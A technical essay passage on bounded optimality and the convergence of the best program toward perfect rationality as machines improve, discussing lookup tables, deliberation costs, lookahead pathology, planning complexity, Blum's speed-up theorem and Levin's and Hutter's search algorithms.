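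Suppose that on round $t$ the agent chooses between a known amount $x_t$ and a reward equal to the binary digit of π at position $2^t$. If nobody can predict these digits efficiently, the agent learns to take the digit when $x_t$ is below ½ and the known amount when $x_t$ is above ½, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. It does this through an auction in which hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money.

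Oesterheld and colleagues show that their agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses it judges. Apart from degenerate cases, no agent with running time $O(g(t))$ can judge all hypotheses with running time $O(g(t))$, but an extra factor that grows arbitrarily slowly is enough. Asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) allows only a constant factor, which would therefore not be enough here. The comparison is a little unfair to Oesterheld and colleagues, because their agent has to learn in any sequence of decisions it meets, while an ABO program only has to suit one set of environments that its designer already knows.

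They contrast their approach with Russell and Subramanian's in similar terms. Bounded optimality moves the problem from the agent to its designer, and finding the optimal program is hard in general. They give a general recipe for their own agents, but these agents behave sensibly only in the limit. One could replace an agent's first million choices with random ones, and it would still meet the criterion as long as later problems and rewards were unchanged. Under bounded optimality, early mistakes can lower a program's value, because that value includes whatever the utility function assigns to its first million steps.

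## Why the best program approaches perfect rationality when the environment stays fixed

The limits in the last section run over more complex environments, or over more time to learn and think. The convergence claim takes its limit over machines, while the task environment stays exactly as it was. Write $B(M)$ for the value of the best program on machine $M$:

$$B(M) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

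For a sequence of ever better machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$, five conditions are enough to prove that $B(M_i)$ never falls as $i$ grows and that it tends to $V(f_{\text{opt}}, \mathbf{E})$, the value of the perfectly rational agent function.

1. The environments, their probabilities and the utility function are the same for every machine.
2. There are finitely many percepts and finitely many actions.
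3. Utility has an upper and a lower bound, and either the task ends after a fixed number of steps or actions matter less and less the later they come.
4. Each machine can imitate the one before it, step for step.
5. For every finite table, all machines from some point on can store it and look up one entry per time step.

### Imitation, including the timing

Under Condition 4, $M_{i+1}$ can produce every agent function that $M_i$ can, so Feasible($M_i$) is a subset of Feasible($M_{i+1}$). The maximum over Feasible($M_{i+1}$) therefore cannot be lower than the maximum over Feasible($M_i$).

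An agent function records what the agent does at every step, so a faster machine imitating a slower one must also match its timing, which means it must be able to wait. Russell and Subramanian mention the "starter's pistol" as the opposite of a deadline, since the mistake is acting too early. Suppose a runner's program takes 3 seconds on $M$ to settle on a stride and then sets off, the pistol goes after 2 seconds, and anyone who leaves before it scores 0. On a machine four times faster, the same program sets off after 0.75 seconds and scores 0, even though it was the best program on $M$. The best value on the faster machine doesn't fall, because another program does the same calculation and then idles until the 3 seconds are up.

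$B(M_i)$ never decreases and never exceeds $V(f_{\text{opt}}, \mathbf{E})$, so it converges to a limit. The conditions so far do not guarantee that this limit equals $V(f_{\text{opt}}, \mathbf{E})$. For example, a sequence of identical machines satisfies condition 4, but its gap never changes.

### The lookup table

A simple lookup table closes the rest of the gap. For every percept sequence that could arise in the first $T$ steps, the table stores the action that $f_{\text{opt}}$ takes. At each step, the program adds the newest percept to the sequence, finds the matching entry and takes the stored action. If the task ends after $T$ steps, its agent function is $f_{\text{opt}}$, so the gap is 0 on every machine that can run it. The best program does at least as well as the table, so $B(M)$ reaches the ceiling after finitely many improvements and stays there.

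When a task never ends, a table can still cover its first $T$ steps. Suppose that each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and that a reward at step $t$ counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as one at the start, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The program follows the table for $T$ steps (numbered from 0) and does nothing afterwards. Up to that point its history matches the perfectly rational one in every environment, so it loses at most the rewards that come later:

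$$\sum_{t=T}^{\infty} \gamma^t = \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a table for 66 steps comes within 0.01 of the perfectly rational value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the table must cover 917 steps. For any margin, however small, there is a number of steps $T$ that achieves it. Once machines are large enough to hold that table, the gap stays smaller than the margin, which completes the proof.

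The claim can fail if the task never ends and the future is not discounted. Suppose the agent sees a random bit at every step, and at step $2j$ it has to repeat the bit it saw at step $j$. It scores 1 if it never makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. By step $2j$ it must be storing $j$ bits, so any machine with finite memory runs out of room and is then certain to make a mistake eventually. The best program on every machine therefore has a value of 0, while the perfectly rational agent function, which follows a simple rule, has a value of 1.

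### How big the table is

A table for $T$ steps has one entry for each percept sequence of length 1 to $T$. If $|\mathbf{O}|$ is the number of possible percepts, that makes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\mathbf{O}|^t$$

entries. The one-bit agent of the last section, with two percepts and 20 steps, needs 2,097,150 of them. With 100 steps there are about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup>, which would fill some 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> one-terabyte drives. For chess, Alex's Notes, a set of web notes on an artificial intelligence textbook, gives a figure of 10<sup>150</sup>.

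These counts are upper limits, and the true requirement may be far smaller. Each environment in Russell and Subramanian's definitions is deterministic, so a given agent function produces only one percept sequence in each. For $N$ environments, a table with $N \times T$ entries covers everything that can happen to an agent following $f_{\text{opt}}$. A task of 100 steps with 1,000 possible environments needs at most 100,000 entries. The table grows towards the full count only if percepts contain new random information at nearly every step.

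The table is only one of the programs the machine can run. The proof uses it to show that some program reaches perfect rationality, but a clever program may do so with a tiny fraction of the memory. For instance, an agent that has to repeat each bit as it arrives needs no table.

### Speed without memory

Speed can sometimes substitute for memory. If the environments have a short description, a program can store the description and compute each entry when needed by following every possible continuation to the end of the task. Following them one at a time takes little memory but requires enormous speed. The next section covers how much.

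A faster machine does not help an agent that must remember more than the machine can store. Suppose the agent sees $n$ random bits, one per step, and scores 1 if it then recites them all. When the last bit arrives, a machine with $m$ bits of memory is in one of at most $2^m$ states, and from each state it recites one particular string. It can therefore succeed on at most $2^m$ of the $2^n$ possible strings, so its chance of success is at most $2^{m-n}$ at any speed. With 1,000 bits to recite and 990 bits of memory, that chance is at most 1 in 1,024.

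Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter has a similar limit. A neural network's running time is roughly proportional to its size, so the largest network that fits in memory sets the longest useful running time. In one of their simulations, a network that runs for $t$ seconds reads an address correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$. If the 2-second network is the largest that fits, accuracy is at most about 0.83. A machine a hundred times faster with the same memory would finish each letter in 0.02 seconds but still misread about one in six.

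The recitation task also shows that convergence can be abrupt. A machine with half the memory it needs for a thousand bits has a value of at most $2^{-500}$. Ten bits short, its value is about a thousandth, and with the last ten bits it jumps to 1. Horvitz's 1987 paper stated a version of the convergence claim that rules out such jumps. Among the desirable properties of reasoning under limited resources, he listed value continuity, meaning that a small change in resources makes only a small change in value. He noted that continuity and bounded optimality together imply that value converges to the optimum as the resources become complete. The table argument reaches the same conclusion without assuming continuity, so it does not guarantee that a machine close to the required size will do nearly as well as one that reaches it.

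### What the proof assumes

The five conditions contain several assumptions that are easy to overlook, because the 1995 definitions build some of them in.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| The environments and their probabilities stay fixed | Every machine aims at the same ceiling, and one table serves all later machines |
| The environment's clock stays fixed | A faster machine gets more computing done between one percept and the next |
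| The utility function stays fixed | The action that was best for one machine's task is best for the next |
| Computing costs nothing, or its cost vanishes | The table's value is the value of its actions, with nothing deducted |
| Memory keeps growing | Some machine can hold the table |
| The environment does not respond to the agent's computing power | Equal actions lead to equal histories, whichever machine produced them |
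| Someone supplies the best program | $B(M)$ is a maximum over programs, and the effort of finding the best one counts for nothing |

Later sections drop the assumptions about the environment, for example by letting rivals buy better machines when the agent does. The proof also assumes that the machine can look up a table entry within one time step, however large its memory grows. A machine that holds an astronomically large table may not be able to do this, because a bigger memory takes up more space and signals take time to cross it.

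### A task where thinking costs something

Time pressure makes thinking costly even when the machine is free to run. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each second of delay costs a fixed amount $c$, the best program for their simple rule-running machine runs the single rule with the highest quality minus $ct$, where $t$ is the rule's running time. To see what this implies for faster machines, take the mail sorter's accuracy curve with a rate of 0.2, which they also used, and a time cost of 0.01 per second. Suppose that there is a rule for every running time and that memory is always large enough to hold it. On a machine of speed $s$, an agent that thinks for $t$ seconds has a net value of

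$$1 - e^{-0.2st} - 0.01t.$$

A perfectly rational agent gives the right answer at once and scores 1. For a real one, it pays to go on thinking as long as quality rises by more than 0.01 per second. The rate of improvement is $0.2s\,e^{-0.2st}$. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives the best thinking time and the quality at that moment:

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(20s)}{0.2s}, \qquad q^* = 1 - \frac{0.05}{s}$$

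| Speed $s$ | Thinking time | Computation done, in seconds' work on the slowest machine | Quality when it stops | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 s | 15.0 | 0.95 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 2.6 s | 26.5 | 0.995 | 0.969 |
| 100 | 0.38 s | 38.0 | 0.9995 | 0.996 |

Thinking time falls while the amount of computation goes up, so the faster agent both answers sooner and thinks harder. The gap is $(0.05/s)(1 + \ln 20s)$. A tenfold speed-up divides it by a little more than six at first and by a little more than seven the next time, and the factor creeps towards ten. On the fastest machine in the table, most of what remains comes from waiting, which costs 0.0038, and little from error, which costs 0.0005. (Below a speed of 1/20 the best program does not think at all, because even the first moment of thought costs more than it gains.)

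The result holds for any quality curve that gets arbitrarily close to 1 with enough work, not just the exponential one. For any $\epsilon > 0$, some amount of work $w$ brings quality to $1 - \epsilon$. On a machine of speed $s$, this work takes $w/s$ seconds, so the time penalty is $0.01w/s$, which vanishes as $s$ grows. The best net value is at least $1 - \epsilon - 0.01w/s$, and $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, so the best net value tends to 1. The quality at which the agent stops is its net value plus the time penalty, so it also tends to 1.

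In Herbert Simon's terms, the best aspiration level rises towards 1 as the machine gets faster. If a designer set the level at 0.95, which is right for a machine of speed 1, and never changed it, the program would stop after 0.15 seconds on the machine of speed 100 and score 0.949. More speed would not raise the score above 0.95. Satisficing approaches perfect rationality only if the designer keeps raising the aspiration level as speed increases.

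Unlike a penalty for time, a fixed cost for the computing itself keeps the best program short of perfect rationality, however fast the machine. Suppose each second's worth of work on the slowest machine also uses electricity that costs 0.01, and that a faster machine uses just as much electricity for the same work. The best net value is then 0.67 at speed 1 and climbs towards 0.80 as speed grows without limit. Delay shrinks towards zero, but the electricity cost remains, so raising quality beyond 0.95 is never worthwhile. The gap closes only if the electricity cost for each piece of work also falls towards zero.

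### Where the cost of information goes to zero

Other theories of bounded rationality leave out the machine and put a price on deliberation directly. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat a decision as a change in probabilities. Before deliberating, the agent would choose option $x$ with probability $p_0(x)$, and afterwards it chooses $x$ with probability $p(x)$. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probability, that costs add up when one narrows in stages, and that a less probable result costs more to reach. Only a logarithm satisfies all of this. The agent then maximises

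$$\mathbb{E}_p[U] - \frac{D(p, p_0)}{\beta},$$

where the first term is expected utility and the second is the cost of moving from $p_0$ to $p$. The distance $D(p, p_0)$ is the average of $\log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$ when $x$ is drawn with the new probabilities. The number $\beta$ sets how cheap information is. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the same parameter as an exchange rate between bits of information and units of utility. The solution is

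$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} p_0(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the agent has no resources and chooses as it would have without thinking. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that it chooses the best option approaches 1, and Ortega and Braun identify this limit with the perfectly rational actor. If two options are worth 1 and 0 and the agent is equally likely to choose either at the start, it picks the better one with probability 0.73 at $\beta = 1$, 0.993 at $\beta = 5$ and 0.99995 at $\beta = 10$. Its expected value minus the penalty for processing information approaches 1 more slowly, with values of 0.62, 0.86 and 0.93.

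One can bound the remaining gap from their formula. The net value of the best choice rule is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_x p_0(x)e^{\beta U(x)}$, and the sum is at least as large as its term for the best option $x^*$, so the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{p_0(x^*)}.$$

For a million equally likely options, the bound is $13.8/\beta$. It is infinite if $p_0(x^*) = 0$, as it should be, because an agent that starts with no chance of choosing the best option never chooses it, however large $\beta$ becomes. The starting probabilities limit which options the agent can choose, as the machine's range of programs does in Russell and Subramanian's framework.

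For sequences of decisions, Ortega and Braun let $\beta$ differ between the agent's choices and its observations. If $\beta$ goes to infinity for choices and to 0 for observations, their recursion becomes the Bellman equation of classical decision theory. If $\beta$ is minus infinity for observations, the agent expects the worst at every turn and plays minimax, even with unlimited resources for choosing. Those resources therefore lead to perfect rationality only if the agent's beliefs are undistorted.

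Ortega and Braun relate $\beta$ to computation by interpreting it in terms of random search. An agent draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and keeps track of the highest number so far. In their example the numbers run from 1 to 10, with high ones rare, and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the result. The expected maximum rises by less with each draw, so the expected net result is highest after about 35 draws. If each draw subtracted only 0.002, the best number of draws would be about 120, and the expected net result would rise from 8.6 to about 9.7. It approaches 10 as the deduction shrinks to zero.

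Ortega and Braun also prove that the choice probabilities for a whole number $\beta$ differ from those of the best of $\beta$ random draws by an amount that shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ grows. This is weaker evidence for the interpretation than it looks, because both sets of probabilities concentrate on the best option exponentially fast, and their difference would shrink this way even if they had little else in common. Ortega and Braun leave the relation between their information costs and the time and memory that algorithms use to future work. Their limit is a convergence result about machines only if the cost of information falls toward zero as machines improve.

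### A model of human estimates

A similar limit appears in psychology. People who have just thought of an irrelevant number tend to give estimates that lean towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of Lieder's doctoral thesis, models the estimate as the result of repeated small adjustments from the anchor. According to *Pause before action*, a later paper that uses the model, the person makes each adjustment by considering a small change to the current estimate, and is more likely to accept it the more probable the new value is and the less probable the old one. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing random samples from a probability distribution.

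In Lieder's illustration, after 250 adjustments the estimates follow the probabilities that Bayesian reasoning assigns to the possible answers, whatever the anchor was. But each adjustment takes time, and the number that minimises the total penalty for error and time is very small, so the best estimate in limited time is still biased towards the anchor. The model predicts that this bias grows when the penalty for time rises and shrinks when the penalty for error rises. Lieder reports that two experiments with people confirmed both predictions. People's estimates therefore become less biased as the penalty for time falls, as the limit requires, although the experiments could not bring that penalty anywhere near zero.

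In the limit, the model approaches the right beliefs but not quite the best action. The final value of a long run of adjustments is a random draw from the Bayesian posterior distribution. If the penalty for a wrong estimate is the square of the error, the perfectly rational answer is the mean of that distribution, and a random draw has twice the penalty on average. To close the remaining gap, an agent would have to keep adjusting its estimate and report the average of the values.

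Lieder's summary also describes a satisficing rule that he found by using a computer to search for the best strategy in a betting task. Participants chose among bets, and looking at a payoff cost the equivalent of one cent. Under the rule, a participant checks each bet's payoff for the most probable outcome and takes the first bet that offers about 16 cents or more, out of a possible 25. This threshold depends on the cost of looking. In a simplified version with payoffs spread evenly from 0 to 25 cents and no shortage of bets, the best threshold is the one at which the expected gain from looking at one more bet equals the cost. The threshold is 18 cents if a look costs one cent, and more than 24 cents if it costs a hundredth of a cent.

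### Value can converge while behaviour does not

The claim concerns the value $B(M)$. In the task with a time cost, the best program always waits a moment before it answers, while the perfectly rational agent answers at once. Their agent functions differ at every speed, even though the difference in value tends to 0. (If time moves in discrete steps, they agree once the whole calculation fits into one step.)

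When actions are equally good, the best program's behaviour may keep changing for ever as computing power grows. In a bet on a fair coin, for example, the best program on one machine might choose heads, the best on the next might choose tails, and so on. The gap to perfect rationality would be 0 throughout, so checking whether behaviour settles would fail to detect convergence.

A small gap guarantees that the best program behaves like $f_{\text{opt}}$ only where deviating would lower its expected score by more than the gap. Suppose that every agent function that skips some precaution scores at least $d$ less than $f_{\text{opt}}$. Once the gap is below $d$, the best program must take the precaution. But $d$ is an average over all environments. If skipping the precaution matters in only one case in a million and lowers the score by a full point there, $d$ is one millionth. The best program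 on the fastest machine in the example above, with a gap of 0.004, could still skip it. A small gap therefore limits the average loss but still allows a total loss in a rare case.

### Programs that get worse on faster machines

The claim also covers only the best program. An ordinary program doesn't necessarily improve with more time, though for years game-playing programs seemed to show that it would. These game-playing programs usually can't follow a game to its end, so they look some number of moves ahead, estimate how good each resulting position is, and work back by minimax as though the estimates were exact. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) summarised a proof that for infinitely many games, looking further ahead makes the decisions more and more random.

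That result rested on a theoretical model of the errors in the estimates. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same thing in a real game with a sensible estimate. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented the game to study the efficiency of search. The board is a grid whose squares hold a 1 or a 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. Nau set the chance of a 1 at about 0.382, which gives both players a reasonable chance of winning. His program rated a position by counting its 1s. He calculated how often the program finds the right move when one choice leads to a forced win and the other to a forced loss.

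He compared this with a variant that has the same rules, estimate and winning criterion but fills the board differently. Each move in the game tree gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a square holds a 1 if the values along the path to it add up to more than zero. Nearby positions in the tree therefore tend to be similar in strength. The table gives the probability of a correct move with 14 moves left.

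| Moves the program looks ahead | Pearl's game | Variant with related positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 0.580 | 0.922 |
| 8 | 0.562 | 0.959 |
| 12 | 0.501 | 0.981 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 |

In Pearl's game the program plays worse the further ahead it searches, apart from a small rise at 11 moves, until at 12 it does no better than a coin toss. At 13 its search reaches a forced result and it plays perfectly. With 15 moves left the pattern is the same: its probability of choosing correctly falls from 0.588 at one move to 0.501 at 13, then rises to 1 at 14. Nau couldn't go further because the computer crashed about 48 hours into the calculation for 16. A simulation of 3,200 random games for each length agreed with his calculated figures to within 4 per cent.

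Each extra move doubles the number of positions at the far end of the search. If the machine's time goes on rating positions, and each takes equally long, a machine about 2,000 times faster can look 12 moves ahead instead of one. A program that always looks as far as it can would get worse over that range, and then become perfect with one further doubling. The best program never gets worse, because a fast machine can look one move ahead and sit idle for the rest of its time. (The assumption of equal time is generous to Nau's program. To count the 1s on both halves of a large board, one has to read every square, and that is about as much work as solving the game.)

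Bad estimates alone don't explain the deterioration, since estimates in Pearl's game get much more accurate towards the end. With three moves left, looking one move ahead finds the right choice 95 per cent of the time. Nau suspected that the cause was the independence of neighbouring positions, and the variant supports him. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested another suggested cause, that all wins lie at the same depth. He ran a program with two ways of rating positions. Deeper search did worse when the program recognised wins only at the very bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels.

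Zuckerman et al. note that in all popular games, such as chess and checkers, programs that searched deeper almost always played better, though no theoretical model supports the belief that they must. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) recounts later work by Nau and others on the opposite effect, in which deeper search leads to worse play. They found it strongest in games with many moves to choose from, little similarity between nearby positions, and estimates that take only a few distinct values. It was not widespread in real games, but it did occur in certain sub-games of chess and in variations of the board game Kalah. It can also occur without an opponent, and *Thinking Too Much* investigates it in programs that find paths across the maps of commercial computer games.

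### Finding the best program

A designer who wants to benefit from the convergence claim has to find a good program for each new machine. Russell and Subramanian offer one result about this for machines that run a sequence of rules, as in the mail sorter. The designer learns one rule for each possible running time from examples, estimates the quality of each, and then calculates the best sequence as if the estimates were right. Suppose each learned rule is within $\epsilon$ of the best rule with its running time, and each quality estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth. Then

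$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \ge B(M) - \epsilon - 2\epsilon_q,$$

where $l$ is the program the designer ends up with. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence by $\epsilon_q$ and underrate a better one by the same amount. If the learned rules are within 0.02 and the estimates within 0.01, the program is within 0.04 of the best. The learning is itself a matter of chance. If each rule and each estimate has a 1 per cent risk of missing its margin, and the best sequence contains five rules, the bound holds with a probability of at least 0.9.

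The number of examples needed grows with the complexity of the rules, but no faster than a fixed power of it. A larger machine can hold more complex rules, so the designer needs more examples to get equally close to that machine's best program. The theorem also requires all examples to come from the same distribution. Russell and Subramanian consider this too restrictive because an agent that learns may change which situations it meets later.

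## How much computation closing the gap takes, and when no single program can close it

The lookup-table proof shows that a large enough machine can make the gap as small as we like, but the size of the lookup table is a poor guide to how large the machine must be. How much a faster machine helps depends on how the computation required grows with the size of the problem. The table below compares the problem sizes a faster machine can handle in the same time.

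| Steps for a problem of size $n$ | Machine 1,000 times faster | Machine 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 1,000 times the size | 1,000,000 times the size |
| $n^3$ | 10 times the size | 100 times the size |
| $2^n$ | size plus 10 | size plus 20 |
| $10^n$ | size plus 3 | size plus 6 |
| $35^n$ | size plus 2 | size plus 4 |

Schoolbook multiplication of two $n \times n$ matrices belongs in the $n^3$ row. Exhaustive search of a game belongs in the exponential rows, where $n$ is the number of moves the program looks ahead and the base is the number of options at each move. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a thousandfold speed-up lets an exhaustive chess program look about two moves further. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, and its machine would have to double in speed about 166 times to make up the difference.

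A better program can help more than a faster machine. Alpha–beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. If the program examines the best moves first, it visits roughly the square root of the full number of positions. In a game with ten options per move, a thousandfold speed-up then lets it search six moves further ahead, compared with three without pruning. The number of positions it visits still grows exponentially with search depth.

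One can translate the extra steps into value. Suppose an agent looks $T$ steps ahead at every decision, and actions and percepts can combine in ten ways at each step. Ignoring everything after step $T$ costs at most an amount proportional to $\gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and looking that far takes about $10^T$ evaluations. A machine $s$ times faster can look $\log_{10} s$ steps further, which multiplies the bound on the gap by

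$$\gamma^{\log_{10} s} = s^{\log_{10}\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the exponent is about −0.046, so a thousandfold speed-up lowers the bound by 27 per cent, and lowering it tenfold takes a machine nearly 10<sup>22</sup> times faster. In the mail-sorting task with a penalty for time, a tenfold speed-up reduced the gap by a factor of more than six. The convergence theorem applies equally to both tasks.

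### Can any program do much better?

Exhaustive search is only one program, so the time it takes doesn't prove that the task is hard. Complexity theorists prove hardness for whole families of problems of growing size. For chess, the family consists of boards with $n \times n$ squares and correspondingly more pieces. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that any program that correctly decides who wins from an arbitrary position needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, at least in the worst case. Their proof doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. But it doesn't establish a minimum computation time for ordinary chess, which has one board size and finitely many positions. It also concerns perfect play, whereas the perfectly rational agent in Russell and Subramanian's example has to score points against fallible grandmasters.

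Planning is much easier if the agent sees everything that matters. In a Markov decision process, the agent observes the current state, and the probabilities of the next state and of the reward depend only on that state and the agent's action. Programs can compute the best policy in polynomial time for a finite horizon, for an infinite horizon with discounting, and for the average cost over an infinite horizon. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that all three versions are P-complete. If a highly parallel algorithm could solve one of them, then such algorithms would exist for every problem that has a polynomial-time solution, which most researchers doubt. When the outcomes of actions are certain, planning is very fast in parallel. Manufacturers often increase computing power by adding processors, but for planning under uncertainty,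 a thousand processors may deliver much less than a thousandfold speed-up.

If the agent has only partial information about the state, the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. Every known method for its hardest problems needs exponential time in the worst case, but unlike for generalised chess, nobody has proved that this is unavoidable.

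A bounded-optimal designer needs only the best policy that fits on the machine. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* analyses this kind of restriction for partially observable processes that run for a finite number of steps. Calculating the expected reward of one small policy is complete for PP, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE. A typical PP problem is deciding whether more than half of a program's random runs succeed. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, the class of problems that can be solved by guessing a candidate and checking it with PP calculations. Limiting the policy's size therefore probably makes the search easier than the unrestricted problem, which is PSPACE-complete, but even scoring one candidate exactly is hard. A designer who needs only an approximate score can simulate the candidate many times and average the rewards.

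When a task has no fixed end, any single program may be unable to close the gap. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, considered agents that have only probabilistic information about the state and act over an infinite or indefinite horizon. They adapted an older result about finite automata with random transitions to show that no program can decide, for every such planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. The result extends to discounted rewards, but there only the exact question is undecidable. A program can still estimate the best achievable value to within 0.01 by looking ahead until the remaining rewards could add less than that. Without discounting, even approximate versions are undecidable.

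In a single environment, the answer to such a question is either yes or no, so one of two trivial programs prints it correctly. These theorems therefore set no lower limit on how powerful a machine must be to close the gap in one fixed environment. They rule out a general method that finds good programs quickly, or at all, for every environment.

### Problems with no fastest program

For some problems, no single program can stay within a constant factor of the best program on every later machine. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 with his speed-up theorem. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) summarises the theorem as showing that some problems have an endless sequence of ever faster and ever longer algorithms, but no fastest one.

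Blum's proof constructs such a problem. It numbers all programs and uses a function $h$ that grows so fast that $h(m+1)$ is at least the square of $h(m)$. The task is to compute a yes-or-no function $F(x)$, which the following procedure defines for $x = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. At each $x$, the procedure looks among the programs numbered up to $x$ that it has not yet crossed off, and finds the lowest-numbered program $i$ that answers $x$ within $h(x-i)$ steps. It sets $F(x)$ to the opposite of that program's answer and crosses the program off. If no program qualifies, $F(x)$ is "no".

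The procedure never crosses off a program that computes $F$. A program can avoid being crossed off only by being slow, so if program $i$ computes $F$, it takes more than $h(x-i)$ steps on all but finitely many inputs $x$. But a faster program for $F$ always exists. The procedure crosses off programs numbered up to $i$ at only finitely many inputs, and the faster program can store a list of these inputs. Beyond the last of them, it only has to simulate programs numbered $i+1$ and higher, whose time limits are at most $h(x-i-1)$. This is no more than the square root of the time that program $i$ needs. (The faster program also has bookkeeping to do, and a faster-growing $h$ makes up for that.) The faster program has a number of its own, so the same argument produces one that is faster still.

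A square root eventually exceeds any constant factor, so no program for $F$ is classically optimal, and by the equivalence theorem none is worst-case ABO for the corresponding task environments. Every real machine still has a best program for $F$, but the best program keeps changing as memory grows, because longer lists fit. No general method produces the lists, because it would have to determine whether a program that has been slow so far will ever answer quickly enough for the procedure to cross it off.

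### Universal search

Blum constructed his problem for the purpose. In many practical problems, unlike his, an answer may be hard to find but easy to check. For example, it may be hard to find two smaller numbers whose product is a given large number, but a single multiplication checks the answer. Leonid Levin devised a universal search for such problems in the early 1970s.

The search runs all programs side by side, giving a program $p$ of length $l(p)$ bits a fraction $2^{-l(p)}$ of the computing time. It checks every output and stops at the first correct one. If $p$ needs time $t$ to find and check a correct answer, the search takes at most $2^{l(p)}\,t$. Hutter also describes a simpler schedule, in which the first program on a list runs at every second step, the second at every second remaining step, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

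The factor $2^{l(p)}$ does not depend on the size of the problem, so universal search is slower than any other program by at most a constant factor. That factor is about 10<sup>30</sup> for a 100-bit program and about 10<sup>301</sup> for a 1,000-bit program, which is 125 characters of code. The guarantee also doesn't help if every program is slow. For example, universal search can be applied to recovering the original of one of King's scrambled strings, because one can check any guess by scrambling it and comparing the results. But if no feasible program can recover the original, universal search fails too.

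Universal search does not quite meet the definition of ABO, either. Russell and Subramanian require a single constant $k$ and a single threshold $n_0$ that work against all rivals, while Levin's factor grows with the length of the rival. If rivals can be arbitrarily long, almost no program for a hard problem passes their test. For any size $n$, some enormous program stores the answers to all problems of that size and looks them up. On a machine with 8 megabytes of memory, rivals have at most 2<sup>26</sup> bits, and one constant covers them all, but that constant is 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup>. (Blum's result does not depend on this detail, because his rivals win even if the constant may differ from one rival to the next.)

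### Searching for proofs

Hutter removed both the need for an easy check and the huge multiplicative factor. His algorithm begins with any correct program for a problem, or just a formal specification of it, and runs three processes in parallel:

- One process, with 10 per cent of the computing time, goes through all proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program $p$ solves the same problem within a time limit $t_p(x)$, and puts each such program on a list.
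- Another process, also with 10 per cent, calculates the time limits of the listed programs for the input at hand and keeps track of the lowest.
- The remaining 80 per cent goes to running the program with the lowest limit so far, for 1 step, then afresh for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it finishes.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as a search through the space of proofs instead of the space of programs. For every program $p$ that provably solves the problem within $t_p(x)$ steps, Hutter's algorithm needs at most

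$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

steps, where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the limit itself, and $c_p$ and $d_p$ do not depend on $x$. The factor of 5 comes from the same doubling schedule that made the universal real-time program four times slower. Four divided by 0.8, the share of computing time that the third process receives, is 5.

The schoolbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices needs just under $2n^3$ steps, and Volker Strassen found one that needs about $n^{2.81}$ times a constant. Nobody knows whether some program needs only $d\,n^2 \log n$ steps for some constant $d$. If one exists, along with proofs that it is correct and this fast, then Hutter's algorithm already multiplies matrices in $5d\,n^2 \log n$ steps plus a constant, even though nobody has found the program.

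The weakness is the additive constant $c_p$, which grows exponentially with the length of the shortest relevant proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, it exceeds 10<sup>302</sup> steps. The algorithm takes these steps only once if it saves its progress through the proofs for later inputs. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and suggests reading his paper as a warning about big-O notation, which hides such constants.

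Hutter's algorithm does not contradict Blum's theorem, because its speed guarantee covers only programs that have proofs of correctness and quickly computable time limits. Blum's function $F$ has faster and faster programs, but the proof system does not contain the required proofs for all of them. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that the system also cannot prove Hutter's algorithm correct, because such a proof would establish the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

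Hutter concludes that combining his algorithm with the shortest program that provably solves the problem adds only a constant number of bits to that program's length, and that the combination still runs within the bound above. In Blum's construction, by contrast, greater speed always requires a longer list. So where proofs are available, a designer doesn't need to write a longer program for each larger machine, at least if one ignores the constants.

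### AIXI

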